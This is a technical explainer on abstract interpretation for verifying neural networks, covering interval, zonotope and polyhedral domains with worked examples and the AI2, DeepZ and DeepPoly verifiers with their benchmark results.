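# Abstract interpretation for verifying neural networks

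## Abstract interpretation and the question a neural network verifier answers

Abstract interpretation is a theory of sound approximation for computer programs. It can be used to prove facts about every possible run of a program without running it. The French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published it in 1977, and for decades its main use was checking ordinary software. Since 2018, researchers have also used it to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in a given finite or infinite set.

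Abstract interpretation is useful because one computation covers all of those inputs. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) took an image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels were already close to white, and allowed each of those pixels to become brighter by its own amount. With 64-bit pixel values, this gives more than 10^1154 different images. A computer classifying a billion billion of them per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. The AI2 analyser proved in a single pass that a convolutional network (a common type for images) labels all the possible images as an 8.

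### Computing with signs

The Cousots' 1977 paper starts with the rule of signs from school arithmetic. Finding the sign of −1515 × 17 doesn't require computing the product. Replacing each number with its sign gives (−) × (+), which is (−) because a negative times a positive is negative. The same calculation covers every other product of a negative and a positive number. For the sum −1515 + 17, however, the calculation becomes (−) + (+), which could have either sign, so it gives (±), meaning "any sign". This is correct but doesn't show that the actual sum, −1498, is negative.

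In general, an *abstract domain* is a family of shapes or constraints that a computer can store, each standing for a set of values. Here the shapes are (+) for the positive numbers, (−) for the negative numbers and (±) for all numbers. The *concretization* function γ maps a shape to the set of all values it contains, so γ((+)) is the set of positive numbers. The *abstraction* function α maps a set of values to a shape that contains it, so α({3, 17}) is (+) and α({−2, 5}) is (±). Applying α and then γ to a set can add values but never removes any. For example, {3, 17} becomes the set of all positive numbers.

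Programs also do things to values. For any operation, let T be the function that takes a set of inputs to the set of all their results. An *abstract transformer*, T#, is the version of the operation that takes a shape and returns a shape containing every possible result. It is sound if, for every shape a,

T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#(a)).

This condition means that when the real operation is applied to every value that the shape a stands for, all the results must lie inside the shape that the transformer returned. For the sum of a negative and a positive number, a transformer that returns (±) meets the condition, but one that returns (−) does not, because −1 + 5 is 4.

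### Why false alarms happen and missed violations do not

Sound steps make a sound analysis. Suppose a program applies T₁ and then T₂, and both have sound abstract transformers. Then

T₂(T₁(γ(a))) ⊆ T₂(γ(T₁#(a))) ⊆ γ(T₂#(T₁#(a))).

The left-hand inclusion holds because T₁# is sound and adding inputs never removes results. The right-hand inclusion holds because T₂# is sound. The argument extends to any number of steps, so the designer of an analyser has to check each kind of operation only once and doesn't have to check whole programs by hand.

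*Precision*, meaning how little a shape contains beyond the values that can really occur, does not carry over in the same way. Suppose a program receives a number x between 0 and 1, copies it into y, and computes z = x − y. The result is always 0. An analyser that keeps one interval per variable has x in [0, 1] and y in [0, 1], so the tightest interval it can guarantee for z is [−1, 1]. Each step is as tight as intervals allow, but the result is loose because separate intervals cannot record that x and y are equal.

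Now suppose the requirement is that z never exceeds 0.5. The program meets it, but the interval [−1, 1] extends past 0.5, so the analyser raises a false alarm. It cannot make the opposite mistake of approving a program that breaks the requirement. If some run broke the requirement, its result would lie inside the final shape but outside the permitted region, so the check that the shape stays within that region would fail.

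A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true property, given enough time. No verifier for programs in general can be both sound and complete and also always finish, because the underlying question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every program. According to École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation*, unsound tools that may run forever are easy to design, sound tools that always finish are much harder, and ones that are also complete are impossible.

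### Loops, and the software of an Airbus

Loops cause much of the difficulty in analysing ordinary software. For a program that sets a counter to 0 and keeps adding 1, an interval analysis gets [0, 0] on entry, [0, 1] after one round, [0, 2] after two, and so on without end. The analysis must find a *fixpoint*, an interval that contains the starting value and that one more round does not enlarge. The Cousots' method for reaching one in finite time is *widening*. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with a much looser one, in this case infinity. Another round leaves [0, ∞) unchanged, so the analysis can stop. The result is sound but gives no upper limit on the counter.

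Astrée, the standard example of abstract interpretation in industry, uses widening. Its developers started work in 2001 at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. According to the school's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero or reading outside an array. The proof took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC.

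Surprisingly, it also raised no false alarms. An analyser that wrongly flags 1% of operations leaves developers with 1,000 false alarms to check in a program with 100,000 operations. According to *AstréeA*, a later paper on a related analyser, people had sometimes thought sound analysers too imprecise to be useful for verification, and the Airbus result disproved this. The precision came partly from special abstract domains that the developers built for digital filters and other constructs common in control software.

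A feedforward neural network, in which data moves only from input to output, is in one respect much easier to analyze than a program with loops. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) represent it as straight-line code in which each neuron is a variable assigned at most once. Without loops, the analysis needs no fixpoint search or widening and finishes after one pass through the layers. But the network has a very large number of nonlinear steps, and Singh and colleagues judge the classical domains poorly suited to those.

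### The verification problem

Each layer of such a network takes a vector x, computes an affine map Wx + b, and applies an activation function to the result. The weights W and the biases b come from training. The activation function studied most in verification research is *ReLU*, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates affine maps and ReLUs, and usually ends with an affine map.

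Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example with two inputs and three ReLUs. It computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂),

which always equals the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and puts in messier weights, of the kind that training produces. On (3, 2) the new network returns 3.049, on (4, 9) it returns 9.026, and on (4, 93) it returns 92.79. It looks like a slightly noisy maximum. But on (100, 0) the same weights give 107.90. When x₂ is small next to x₁, one of the three ReLUs switches to zero, and the approximation goes wrong. None of the three tests falls in that region.

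A verifier is meant to settle such questions for a whole region of inputs. Given a network N, an input set X and a set C of acceptable outputs, it tries to prove that N(x) lies in C for all x in X. For Bollig's second network, X could be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 100, and C all outputs up to 101. The claim is false in this case because the input (100, 0) gives an output above 101.

An abstract-interpretation verifier encloses X in a shape, applies the abstract transformer of each layer in turn, and looks at where the final shape lies. If T#_N stands for all the layers' transformers in sequence, the test is whether

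γ(T#_N(α(X))) ⊆ C.

If the final shape lies entirely inside C, the claim holds. Otherwise, the points outside C may be real outputs or points added by the over-approximation, so the verifier has to return "unknown" unless it can find an actual input that breaks the condition.

C is hard to write down for an image classifier. Bollig points out that anyone who could state mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network. It is far easier to state that small changes to a picture should not change its label. *Local robustness* is the property that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same label. It has become the standard test case, largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network mislabels them.

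In the most common version, the distance limits the change to each pixel separately. X contains every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i, where x is the original image and ε is the stated distance. The network produces one score per label and picks the label with the highest score, so for label L, the condition C is that the score y_L exceeds every other score. Both X and C can be written as linear inequalities, which are convenient for a verifier.

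Some properties do not depend on a sample input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs are quantities such as distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write rules for whole regions of them. Singh and colleagues consider such global properties hard to formulate for images and text because a single pixel has no comparable meaning.

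### The price of an exact answer

A verifier can in principle avoid false alarms entirely for a ReLU network. Once each ReLU is fixed as either on (passing its input) or off (returning zero), the whole network reduces to one affine map, and the search for a violating input becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a solver has to check them all in the worst case. Even the tiny ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex avoids trying every pattern from the start by first solving only the linear part of the problem and ignoring the ReLU constraints.

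Tricks like these help on many networks but are unlikely to help on all of them, because the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the large class NP. Katz and colleagues proposed this result, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the proof. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. The inputs represent true/false variables, small groups of neurons act as NOT and OR gates, and the final layer counts how many clauses of the formula are true. Some input reaches the full count exactly when the formula has a solution.

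The catch is that network inputs are real numbers, so something has to force each one to be 0 or 1. The original construction let values in between slip through. Sälzer and Lange used

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

instead, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

The problem stays hard even for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows it for networks in which no layer has more than four neurons. The same paper shows that if the output of such a narrow network is fed back as its input, with no limit on the number of rounds, it is undecidable whether the network ever reaches a forbidden region, just as for ordinary programs. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap, however, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time method.

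(Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a violating input. Proving that none exists is its mirror image, which is coNP-complete.)

Unless P = NP, no verifier for ReLU networks can be sound, complete and fast on every problem, so a sound verifier has to give up either completeness or speed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes both options. Complete verifiers use branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, and their running time is exponential in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers replace the exact problem with an approximation that they can solve in polynomial time. A single pass of abstract interpretation is an incomplete method. Better shapes make it return "unknown" less often, but unless P = NP, no choice of shapes can eliminate that answer and keep the analysis fast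 on every network.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the stated property on the stated set of inputs. The proof about the handwritten 8 covers brightening 84 pixels of one image. It does not cover the same 8 tilted by ten degrees, or an 8 in someone else's handwriting. Astrée's proof for the A340 rules out run-time errors but does not show that the software's control laws are good. Most proofs about networks also assume exact real arithmetic, while the chip that runs the network rounds.

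The property can be a poor stand-in for what people want. Singh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, which is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy. They also report on work which found that robustness proofs for networks with standard training relied on input features that make no sense to a human. From this they conclude that a network can satisfy its specification and still not deserve trust.

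Someone has to choose X and C, and the choice can go out of date. Singh and colleagues recommend that domain experts write the specifications before deployment and that a monitor then check for inputs unlike the training data. When the monitor finds such inputs, the experts write new specifications and the developers repair or retrain the network.

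## Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra: how AI2 analyses a network

How often a verifier has to answer "unknown" depends largely on the shapes it computes with. AI2 can use several kinds, and Gehr and colleagues compare three of them on an example small enough to check by hand. The input set has four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the network is a single affine layer:

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, y₂ = x₂.

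The property to prove is that y₁ never falls below −2. It holds because the four points give y₁ the values −1, 1, −1 and 2. Four points can be checked without a verifier, but the same calculations apply when the input set is infinite.

### Boxes

The *box* domain, or interval domain, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each variable, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ. The smallest box around the four points is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. Within it, y₁ can be as low as 2 × 0 − 3 = −3 and as high as 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The interval [−3, 3] extends below −2, so the analysis cannot prove the property.

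The value −3 comes from the corner (0, 3), which isn't one of the four points. The only point with x₁ = 0 has x₂ = 1. A box doesn't record how x₁ and x₂ depend on each other, so it contains every combination of values within their ranges.

Boxes take very little computation. For an output Σwᵢxᵢ + b, the lower bound uses lᵢ where wᵢ is positive and uᵢ where it is negative, and the upper bound does the reverse. Bounding an affine layer therefore takes roughly as much computation as running it twice. ReLU is even simpler, since it maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

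Box analysis loses precision at an affine layer because the result has to be a box again. The layer in the example turns a square of area 4 into a slanted parallelogram of area 8, and the smallest upright box containing the parallelogram has area 12. The next layer starts from this larger box, so the excess tends to build up with depth.

### Zonotopes

A *zonotope* is a centre-symmetric shape in which each variable is a linear expression over shared noise symbols. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2009), in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, implemented the domain for analysing ordinary numerical programs. Each variable has the form

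x = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₚεₚ,

where α₀ is the central value and each noise symbol εⱼ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The range of x is α₀ plus or minus |α₁| + … + |αₚ|. Two variables that use the same noise symbol depend on each other, and this is the information that a box lacks.

For the four points, Gehr and colleagues use

x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

Setting ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −1 and ε₃ = 1 gives the point (1, 3), for example, and other settings give the other three. The corner (0, 3) is outside, because x₁ = 0 requires ε₁ = −1, and then x₂ is at most 2. Substituting into the layer gives

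y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃,

which lies in [−2, 2]. This proves the property. If x₁ and x₂ had used separate symbols, the coefficients would have added up to 3 and the range would again have been [−3, 3]. The improvement comes entirely from ε₁, which occurs in both variables and partly cancels. In the same way, a zonotope analysis of the program that subtracts a copy of x from x gives exactly 0, where intervals gave [−1, 1].

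The zonotope domain handles affine layers without losing precision, because the affine image of a zonotope is another zonotope. To compute it, the analyser multiplies W by the vector of central values and by the vector of coefficients for each noise symbol, then adds b to the new centre. With p noise symbols, this takes about as much computation as running the layer p + 1 times. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image may vary independently, p starts at 784.

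### Polyhedra

A convex *polyhedron* is the set of all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. Cousot and Halbwachs (1978), in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, introduced this domain. As *Applications of Polyhedral Computations* explains, the aim was to find linear equalities and inequalities that hold between a program's variables. Four inequalities describe the example exactly as tightly as a convex shape can:

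x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁.

They define a quadrilateral with the four points as its corners. Its range for y₁ is [−1, 2], the true one.

| Domain | Area of the input shape | Range for y₁ | Proves y₁ ≥ −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | [−3, 3] | no |
| Zonotope | 3 | [−2, 2] | yes |
| Polyhedron | 2 | [−1, 2] | yes |

Affine layers are exact for polyhedra too, but almost every other operation takes a lot of computation. Finding the range of one variable means solving a linear program, whereas for a zonotope it means adding up absolute values. Joining two polyhedra requires computing their convex hull, and the classic method converts the inequalities into a list of corners. A box around a 784-pixel image needs only 1,568 inequalities but has more than 10²³⁶ corners.

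*Fast Polyhedra Abstract Domain* (2017) describes polyhedra as the most expressive numerical domain and the one that needs the most time and memory, both exponential in the worst case. In *The Gauge Domain*, Venet considers the convex hull computations on polyhedra impractical for real-size programs.

The difference between these domains was already clear in earlier work outside neural networks. Ghorbal and colleagues analysed an industrial digital filter whose output provably stays between −0.20 and 1.20. Boxes gave no finite bounds, and the polyhedra analysis had not finished when they stopped it after 24 hours. Zonotopes took half a second and gave [−3.81, 4.81], which is several times too wide.

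### Cutting and joining at a ReLU

ReLU is not affine, so zonotopes and polyhedra can't pass through it as easily as through an affine layer. But it is affine on each side of zero, so for each neuron, AI2 cuts the shape where the input xᵢ is 0, applies the right affine map to each part, and joins the results into one shape.

Max pooling and convolution layers fit the same pattern. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, needs one case for each value that could be the largest. Convolution is an affine map with many repeated weights. For example, a 2 × 2 filter sliding over a 4 × 4 image becomes a 9 × 16 matrix. AI2 therefore needs only three main operations from a domain (affine maps, cuts and joins), so Gehr and colleagues could use the domains from Apron, an existing program analysis library.

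In the example, the zonotope gave y₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, with range [−2, 2]. The neuron is *unstable*, meaning that its input may be negative or positive over the input set. AI2 approximates the positive half by restricting ε₂ to [0, 1] and the negative half by restricting it to [−1, 0]. The split is inexact, since the "positive" piece still reaches y₁ = −1, at ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0 and ε₃ = 1.

ReLU then flattens the negative piece onto the line y₁ = 0. This flat piece lies inside the positive one, so their join is the positive piece. The other neuron's input, y₂, is always at least 1, so its ReLU changes nothing. The final shape has y₁ in [−1, 2] and y₂ in [1, 3].

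This is tight enough to prove that y₂ ≥ y₁ everywhere in the shape, so the network gives every input the second label. It is too loose to prove that y₁ ≥ 0, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. Boxes give ranges of [0, 3] for y₁ and [1, 3] for y₂, which prove that y₁ ≥ 0 but not that y₂ ≥ y₁, because they include the corner (3, 1).

Cuts are a problem for zonotopes in general. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) point out in *A logical product approach to zonotope intersection* that the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, and that there is no best zonotope to approximate it with. Joins have a similar problem. Goubault and Putot (2009) note in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* that their domain has minimal upper bounds but no least ones. There can be several zonotopes around the two halves that cannot shrink further, and none of them lies inside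 all the others, so an analyser has to pick one.

An example from Ghorbal and colleagues shows what a join can lose. In one case x = 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂, and in the other x = 1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂. Their join is

x = 2 + ε₂ + 3εᵤ,

where εᵤ is a new symbol. The range is [−2, 6], exactly the union of the original ranges [0, 6] and [−2, 4]. But ε₁ has disappeared, because its coefficients had opposite signs, and so has any link between x and other variables that depend on ε₁. Later layers can no longer use that link to cancel errors.

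### Keeping several zonotopes apart

An analyser could avoid this loss by never joining, but each unstable neuron could then double the number of pieces, causing the same exponential growth that exact solvers face. AI2 compromises by using the *bounded powerset*, which keeps up to N separate zonotopes. When there are more than N, AI2 joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain.

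Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network for which this matters. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its hidden neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, h₂ = 3x₂ + 1.

After the ReLUs, the scores for classes A and B are

A = max(0, h₁) + 1.1 max(0, h₂) − 3,
B = −max(0, h₁) + max(0, h₂) + 1.2.

Class B always scores higher, but only by 0.1 at the input (1, 0). If the analyser joins the two halves at h₁ = 0, the resulting zonotope includes a point where both scores are 1.2, so the proof fails. If it keeps the halves separate, neither contains such a point and the proof succeeds.

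### What AI2 proved in 2018

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They took 10 images from each dataset and six brightening bounds δ between 0.001 and 0.085, giving 60 properties per dataset. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, every pixel at or above 1 − δ may take any value from its original brightness up to 1. All other pixels stay fixed. These input sets are narrower than those of the usual robustness property, in which every pixel may change.

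The largest fully connected MNIST network had nine layers of 200 neurons. AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, none of them for a δ above 0.005. It proved 43 with single zonotopes and 45 with up to 64 zonotopes. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, it proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. The large gain came from recording dependencies, which boxes don't do. Keeping up to 64 zonotopes apart added little on the MNIST network, which isn't very surprising, since six unstable neurons can already produce 64 pieces and the network has 1,800 neurons.

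Gehr and colleagues don't report results for full polyhedra, because analysing a network with them took several days even for the smallest networks, which had 60 neurons. Analysis with single zonotopes took less than 10 seconds per property on average for the fully connected MNIST networks.

The AI2 paper also reports results for Reluplex, the exact solver, on the same MNIST properties with a limit of one hour each. On networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within minutes and proved roughly as many properties as AI2. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, it proved 3 properties, while AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57. On the nine-layer network, it proved none. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had already proved.

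The comparison leaves out Reluplex's ability to disprove properties. On the nine-layer network, Reluplex disproved some of the properties and returned counterexamples, whereas AI2 can only return "unknown" when a property is false. Anderson and colleagues later built Charon, which searches for counterexamples, chooses the abstract domain with a learned policy, and splits the input region when a proof fails. Charon solved 16.6 times as many of their benchmarks as Reluplex.

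AI2 analysed convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, whereas Reluplex could not handle convolutional networks. AI2 finished within 1.5 minutes per property for MNIST and within an hour for CIFAR-10. On the MNIST network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes when δ was 0.025 or more, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of them at 0.025 and at 0.045.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare training methods meant to protect networks against a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attack moves an image along one computed direction, so the possible altered images form a line segment, which a zonotope represents exactly. For 20 images, they searched for the longest segment that AI2 could prove safe. The average length was 0.026 for the undefended network. Two of the defences raised it to 0.031 and 0.042, while training on a stronger, multi-step version of the attack raised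 it to 0.209. These proofs cover only one direction per image, so they don't rule out attacks in other directions.

### DeepZ: one formula per unstable neuron

Cutting and joining at every unstable neuron is slow as well as imprecise. Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced it with a single formula in a verifier called DeepZ. If a neuron's input x has the range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, its output becomes

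y = λx + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

and ε is a new noise symbol between −1 and 1. Neurons that are not unstable need no approximation. Their output is x if the input is always positive, and 0 if it is never positive.

The formula describes a strip between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (u, u), and has slope λ. ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line between l and u. The lower line is y = λx, and ReLU never falls below it because λ is between 0 and 1. The strip therefore contains every possible pair of input and output, which makes the transformer sound. The vertical gap between the lines is 2μ, so the new noise symbol has coefficient μ to span it.

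For an input in [−2, 2], λ and μ are both 0.5, and the output is

y = 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5ε.

The approximated output y ranges from −1 (at x = −2, ε = −1) to 2 (at x = 2, ε = 1). As with AI2's method, this range includes negative numbers, which a ReLU never returns. A box would give the tighter range [0, 2], but it would not record how y depends on x, so terms in x could no longer cancel in later layers.

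DeepZ uses this slope, even though the strip then includes negative values, because it minimises the strip's area. For inputs in [−2, 2], that area is 4 in the input-output plane, compared with 8 for the box. A flatter strip would have to be thicker to include (u, u), as would a steeper one to include (l, 0). Polyhedra can represent the smallest convex shape around the curve, a triangle with area 2, but zonotopes cannot because their sides come in parallel pairs. DeepPoly, the same group's next verifier, does not have this restriction.

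Applied to Anderson and colleagues' network, the formula makes keeping two zonotopes apart unnecessary. The input h₁ ranges over exactly [−2, 2], and substituting the formula for max(0, h₁) gives

B − A = 2.1 − x₁ + 2.7x₂ − ε.

This is at least 0.1, so a single zonotope proves the property. But neither method is always more precise. On the four-point example, DeepZ's formula does worse than AI2's cut and join. For the point (1, 1), it allows y₁ to be as high as 1.5 while y₂ is 1, so it cannot prove y₂ ≥ y₁.

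Singh, Gehr and colleagues found AI2 significantly slower and less precise than DeepZ on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons. DeepZ also uses the same kind of strip, with a different slope, to cover the sigmoid and tanh activation functions, which AI2 did not cover.

Applying the formula takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols, and every unstable neuron adds one. Larger input sets make more neurons unstable, so they take longer to analyse and their properties are harder to prove. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, in 5 seconds on average. At 0.2 it proved 79% in 7 seconds, and at 0.3 it proved 37% in 17 seconds.

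DeepZ's headline result is for a larger convolutional network for MNIST, with 88,500 hidden neurons. On the first 100 test images, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties at a distance of 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. The network's developers had trained it with DiffAI, a method that runs abstract interpretation during training so that the finished network is easier to prove robust. The result therefore doesn't show that DeepZ could verify an ordinarily trained network of that size.

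It also did not carry over to harder images. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, also trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved 50% of the properties at a distance of 0.006, about one and a half steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

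## DeepPoly and ERAN: linear bounds traced back to the input

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) restricts polyhedra to avoid DeepZ's parallel-sided strips while keeping the computation fast enough for large networks. Its verifier, DeepPoly, keeps one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and an interval for each variable. The linear bounds may refer only to variables that come earlier in the network. A DeepPoly shape over n variables has 2n linear inequalities plus the intervals, whereas a general polyhedron can have any number of inequalities.

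DeepPoly treats each neuron as two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the activation function's output. The weighted sum is already linear, so it serves as both the lower and upper linear bound without approximation.

### One line below the curve instead of two

Suppose an unstable ReLU has input x in [l, u] and output y. DeepPoly's rule is

λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), where λ is either 0 or 1.

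The upper bound is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, which is also the upper side of DeepZ's strip. The two natural lower bounds are y = λx with λ = 0 or λ = 1. Keeping both gives the triangle that polyhedra can represent. DeepPoly keeps only the one that leaves less area below the upper bound. The area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1, so DeepPoly uses λ = 0 when −l ≥ u and λ = 1 otherwise.

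For an input in [−1, 3], DeepPoly's shape has area 2, DeepZ's strip has area 3 and the triangle has area 1.5. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, but neither shape contains the other. For an input in [−2, 2], for example, both areas are 4 when DeepPoly uses λ = 0. DeepPoly is tighter at x = −2, where it allows only 0 and DeepZ allows outputs down to −1. DeepZ is tighter at x = 2, where it allows outputs down to 1 and DeepPoly allows them down to 0. DeepZ can therefore sometimes prove a property that DeepPoly can't.

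Keeping both lower lines adds only one inequality per neuron, but the number of bounds grows exponentially when the next layer adds neurons together. If two neurons have two lower bounds each, their sum has four, one for each combination. A sum of p such neurons with positive weights has 2ᵖ lower bounds. For p = 100, that is about 10³⁰ inequalities for a single variable, and later layers would multiply that number again.

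### Back-substitution on a small network

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with 12 variables. The inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and the network computes

x₃ = x₁ + x₂, x₄ = x₁ − x₂,
x₅ = max(0, x₃), x₆ = max(0, x₄),
x₇ = x₅ + x₆, x₈ = x₅ − x₆,
x₉ = max(0, x₇), x₁₀ = max(0, x₈),
x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1, x₁₂ = x₁₀.

The outputs x₁₁ and x₁₂ are the scores of two labels. The aim is to prove that x₁₁ is always higher.

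Both x₃ and x₄ range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs after them are unstable. The two choices of λ enclose the same area here, and DeepPoly takes λ = 0:

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1, 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.

These bounds put x₅ and x₆ in [0, 2]. Adding the two intervals would give x₇ an upper bound of 4. *Back-substitution* does better by replacing the variables in a bound by their own linear bounds, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain:

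x₇ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The improvement comes from x₂ cancelling once the bound is written in terms of the inputs. When a variable has a negative coefficient, DeepPoly substitutes the variable's lower bound when computing an upper bound, and its upper bound when computing a lower bound.

The lower bound of x₇ is 0, so the next ReLU gives x₉ = x₇ exactly. (With DeepZ's formula, x₇ would have the range [−1, 3], so this ReLU would need an approximation too.) The range of x₈ is [−2, 2], which gives 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1. Back-substitution then puts x₁₁ in [1, 5.5] and x₁₂ in [0, 2].

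Subtracting these intervals gives [−1, 5.5] for x₁₁ − x₁₂, which proves nothing. DeepPoly instead treats the difference as a new variable and bounds it as one expression:

x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1.

The approximated variable x₁₀ cancels, and the range is [1, 4]. This proves that every input in the square gets the first label.

Back-substitution for one variable takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the size of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. Each step back multiplies a row of coefficients by a weight matrix, and there are up to L steps. Doing this for every neuron takes time proportional to n³L² in the worst case. The variables in a layer don't depend on each other, so a computer can bound them in parallel. A user can also stop the substitution a few layers back and insert the stored intervals there, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

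### DeepPoly against DeepZ

Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, leaving out those that a network misclassified, and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε. Each verifier ran on a single thread. On the 610-neuron MNIST network where DeepZ had already beaten AI2, DeepPoly was faster and proved more properties than both.

The larger experiments compare only DeepPoly and DeepZ:

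| Network (hidden neurons) | ε | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly's speed relative to DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (1,810) | 0.01 | 69% | 46% | up to 4 times faster |
| MNIST, fully connected (4,106) | 0.01 | 79% | 58% | up to 2.5 times faster |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh (3,010) | 0.015 | 94% | 1% | over 2 times faster |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected (7,178) | 0.001 | 84% | 64% | up to 4.5 times faster |
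| MNIST, convolutional (34,688) | 0.2 | 78% | 79% | 9 times slower |
| MNIST, convolutional (34,688) | 0.3 | 43% | 37% | 5 times slower |
| MNIST, convolutional (88,500) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 3 times slower |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (62,464) | 0.008 | 40% | 33% | 7 times slower |

DeepPoly clearly outperforms DeepZ on the fully connected networks. On the convolutional ones, all trained with DiffAI, it gains a few percentage points at best and takes much longer (400 seconds per image on the largest). Neurons in a convolutional layer depend on only a few neurons in the previous layer, and DeepZ's representation exploits this better. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but DeepZ is slightly ahead in one row of their table and on some smaller networks trained with DiffAI.

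The distances are also small. On the usual 256-step brightness scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of one step, so each proof for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

### A proof for rotated images

Rotation is harder for a verifier because it changes many pixels together. Singh and colleagues took an MNIST image of a 3, let every pixel change by up to 0.001, and then rotated the image by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. The smallest box around all the resulting images also contains many images that are not rotations of a 3, and DeepPoly could not prove the property for this box.

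They therefore divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree. They split each range into 300 slices, ran an interval analysis of the rotation algorithm on each slice, and put one box around the results. DeepPoly then proved the label for each of the 220 boxes, and together these proofs cover every angle. The computation took about eight minutes for one image on the 610-neuron network. With only one slice per range, the boxes were looser and the proof failed.

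### ERAN, GPUPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly became part of ERAN, a toolbox from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich that also contains DeepZ and replaces AI2. ERAN's GPUPoly component runs DeepPoly's analysis on graphics processors, which makes it practical to analyze much larger networks. The lab supplies example networks with up to 967,000 neurons. The RefineZono and RefinePoly components use linear and integer programming solvers to tighten the bounds from DeepZ or DeepPoly.

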